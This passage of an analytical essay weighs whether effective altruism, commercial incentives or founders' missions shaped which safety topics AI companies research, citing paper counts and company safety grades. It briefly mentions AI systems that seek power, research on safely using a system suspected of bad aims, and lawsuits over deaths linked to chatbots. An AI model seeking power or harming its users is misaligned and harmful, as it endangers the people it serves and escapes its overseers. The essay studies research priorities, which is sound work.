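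People with ties to effective altruism helped to create some of the research that companies later had commercial reasons to continue. One of the best examples is a 2017 paper on learning from human preferences by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind. Three of its six authors, Paul Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, have documented ties to effective altruism, and their method became the basis of reinforcement learning from human feedback.

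These accounts show that the movement spread certain ideas and helped people find jobs, but not how much research companies would have done without it. *Mind the Gap!* supports its claim partly by matching technical problems to older arguments. For example, it matches the problem of harmful side effects to Nick Bostrom's example of an AI that turns the world into paper clips. But Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky were writing about AI before effective altruism had its name, so the match is better evidence for the influence of ideas about existential risk than for the influence of the movement that later adopted them.

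### The commercial and founding-mission cases

Delaney and colleagues think companies have business reasons to do safety research, because it can improve their reputation, help them comply with regulation and make their models more useful. The topics the high-tie developers chose up to mid-2024 fit this explanation well, since the largest category, improving human feedback, was also the most commercially useful.

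Only three of the 80 papers in the review were about systems that seek power, a central worry of people who fear extinction from AI. One would expect more if that fear had decided the research agenda. Reducing a system's tendency to seek power may also make it worse at carrying out long plans, an ability customers want. None of the papers were about preventing harm from interactions between AI systems, or about safely using a system that its developers suspect of having bad aims.

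This argument has limits because each paper went into a single category, even though work on interpretability or honesty could also help developers detect a system that seeks power. The companies may simply have chosen topics on which they could make progress with the models they had. By 2026, they were also doing more research on model organisms, which is hard to explain by sales alone.

The commercial explanation also doesn't easily account for the differences between companies. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta all want good reputations and useful models, and they face regulation. They have responded with research on fairness, security and reliability. Anthropic and OpenAI do more on extreme risks, and explaining this requires adding that they depend more on their models or that they compete for recruits who value such work. The second reason involves ties to effective altruism, because many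 of those recruits come from the community that Ahmed and colleagues describe.

The founding-mission explanation fits Google DeepMind better, since its parent company has little direct need to sell interpretability research. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge this motive at all three companies but leave it out of their forecasts, partly because it is unclear how a general wish to reduce risk would lead a company to favor one topic over another.

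Musk's record is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, in which a worried founder is enough. In a fuller version, the founders must also hire safety researchers early and let them publish, which Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind did and xAI mostly did not. This version fits all four companies, but it is close to the claim that companies do safety research when they decide to. It also doesn't explain where the founders got their views or found the researchers.

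### Which risks, or how much research?

Effective altruism may have changed which risks companies study more than how much they study safety. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies neglect the harms their products cause in use, and they blame both commercial incentives and an "x-risk" (existential-risk) ideology. In their account, people who hold this ideology see the model itself as the source of danger, because it might one day act on its own.

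They cite OpenAI as an example. Some of its early work examined how people misused its models after release, but they think its focus later moved towards existential risks and profitable products. They also think companies increasingly treat bias as part of a model's personality and something researchers can correct before release. Traditionally, researchers looked for bias in a model's data and in the different results it gives to different groups of people.

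Others worry about the community's isolation. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world outside universities and may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its faults. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* warns of a "monoculture" in which a small group relies on trust and reputation and comes to share the same blind spots. It proposes that researchers publish their materials so outsiders can check and challenge their claims.

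The broad counts fit the view that ties to effective altruism affect which safety topics companies study more than how much safety research they publish. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta publish a lot of safety research, broadly defined, while Anthropic and OpenAI lead on extreme risks. If the movement just made companies care more about all kinds of safety, the developers with more ties should lead both counts. However, the broad count omits some of Anthropic's work and favours large companies, so such a lead could be hard to see there.

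Developers with more ties to effective altruism received better grades from the Institute for current harms: Anthropic got a B- and both OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, compared with a D- for Meta and an F for xAI. This is the opposite of what we would expect if attention to extreme risks came at the expense of present ones. However, the grades depend partly on safety benchmarks, which capture few of the harms that Strauss and colleagues have in mind. Families have also sued OpenAI and Google over deaths that they link to chatbots.

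Customers seem to have a lot to do with which present harms companies study, judging by the paper counts in Strauss and colleagues. The six universities published about 2.3 times as many papers on generative AI as the five companies. They published 53 papers on misinformation to the companies' eight, and 53 on medicine to the companies' nine. But on accuracy, which includes hallucinations and coding errors, the universities published 28 and the companies 24. Inaccurate answers drive customers away, while much of the harm from misinformation falls on people who never paid for the model.

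These figures combine Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with Meta and Microsoft, so they can't show how much of the neglect is due to ideology. Separate figures for each company would help. If Meta and Microsoft publish as little on misinformation and medicine, relative to their size, as Anthropic does, commercial incentives would be enough to explain the neglect. If they publish much more, that would considerably strengthen the case that ideas about existential risk have drawn researchers away from present harms.
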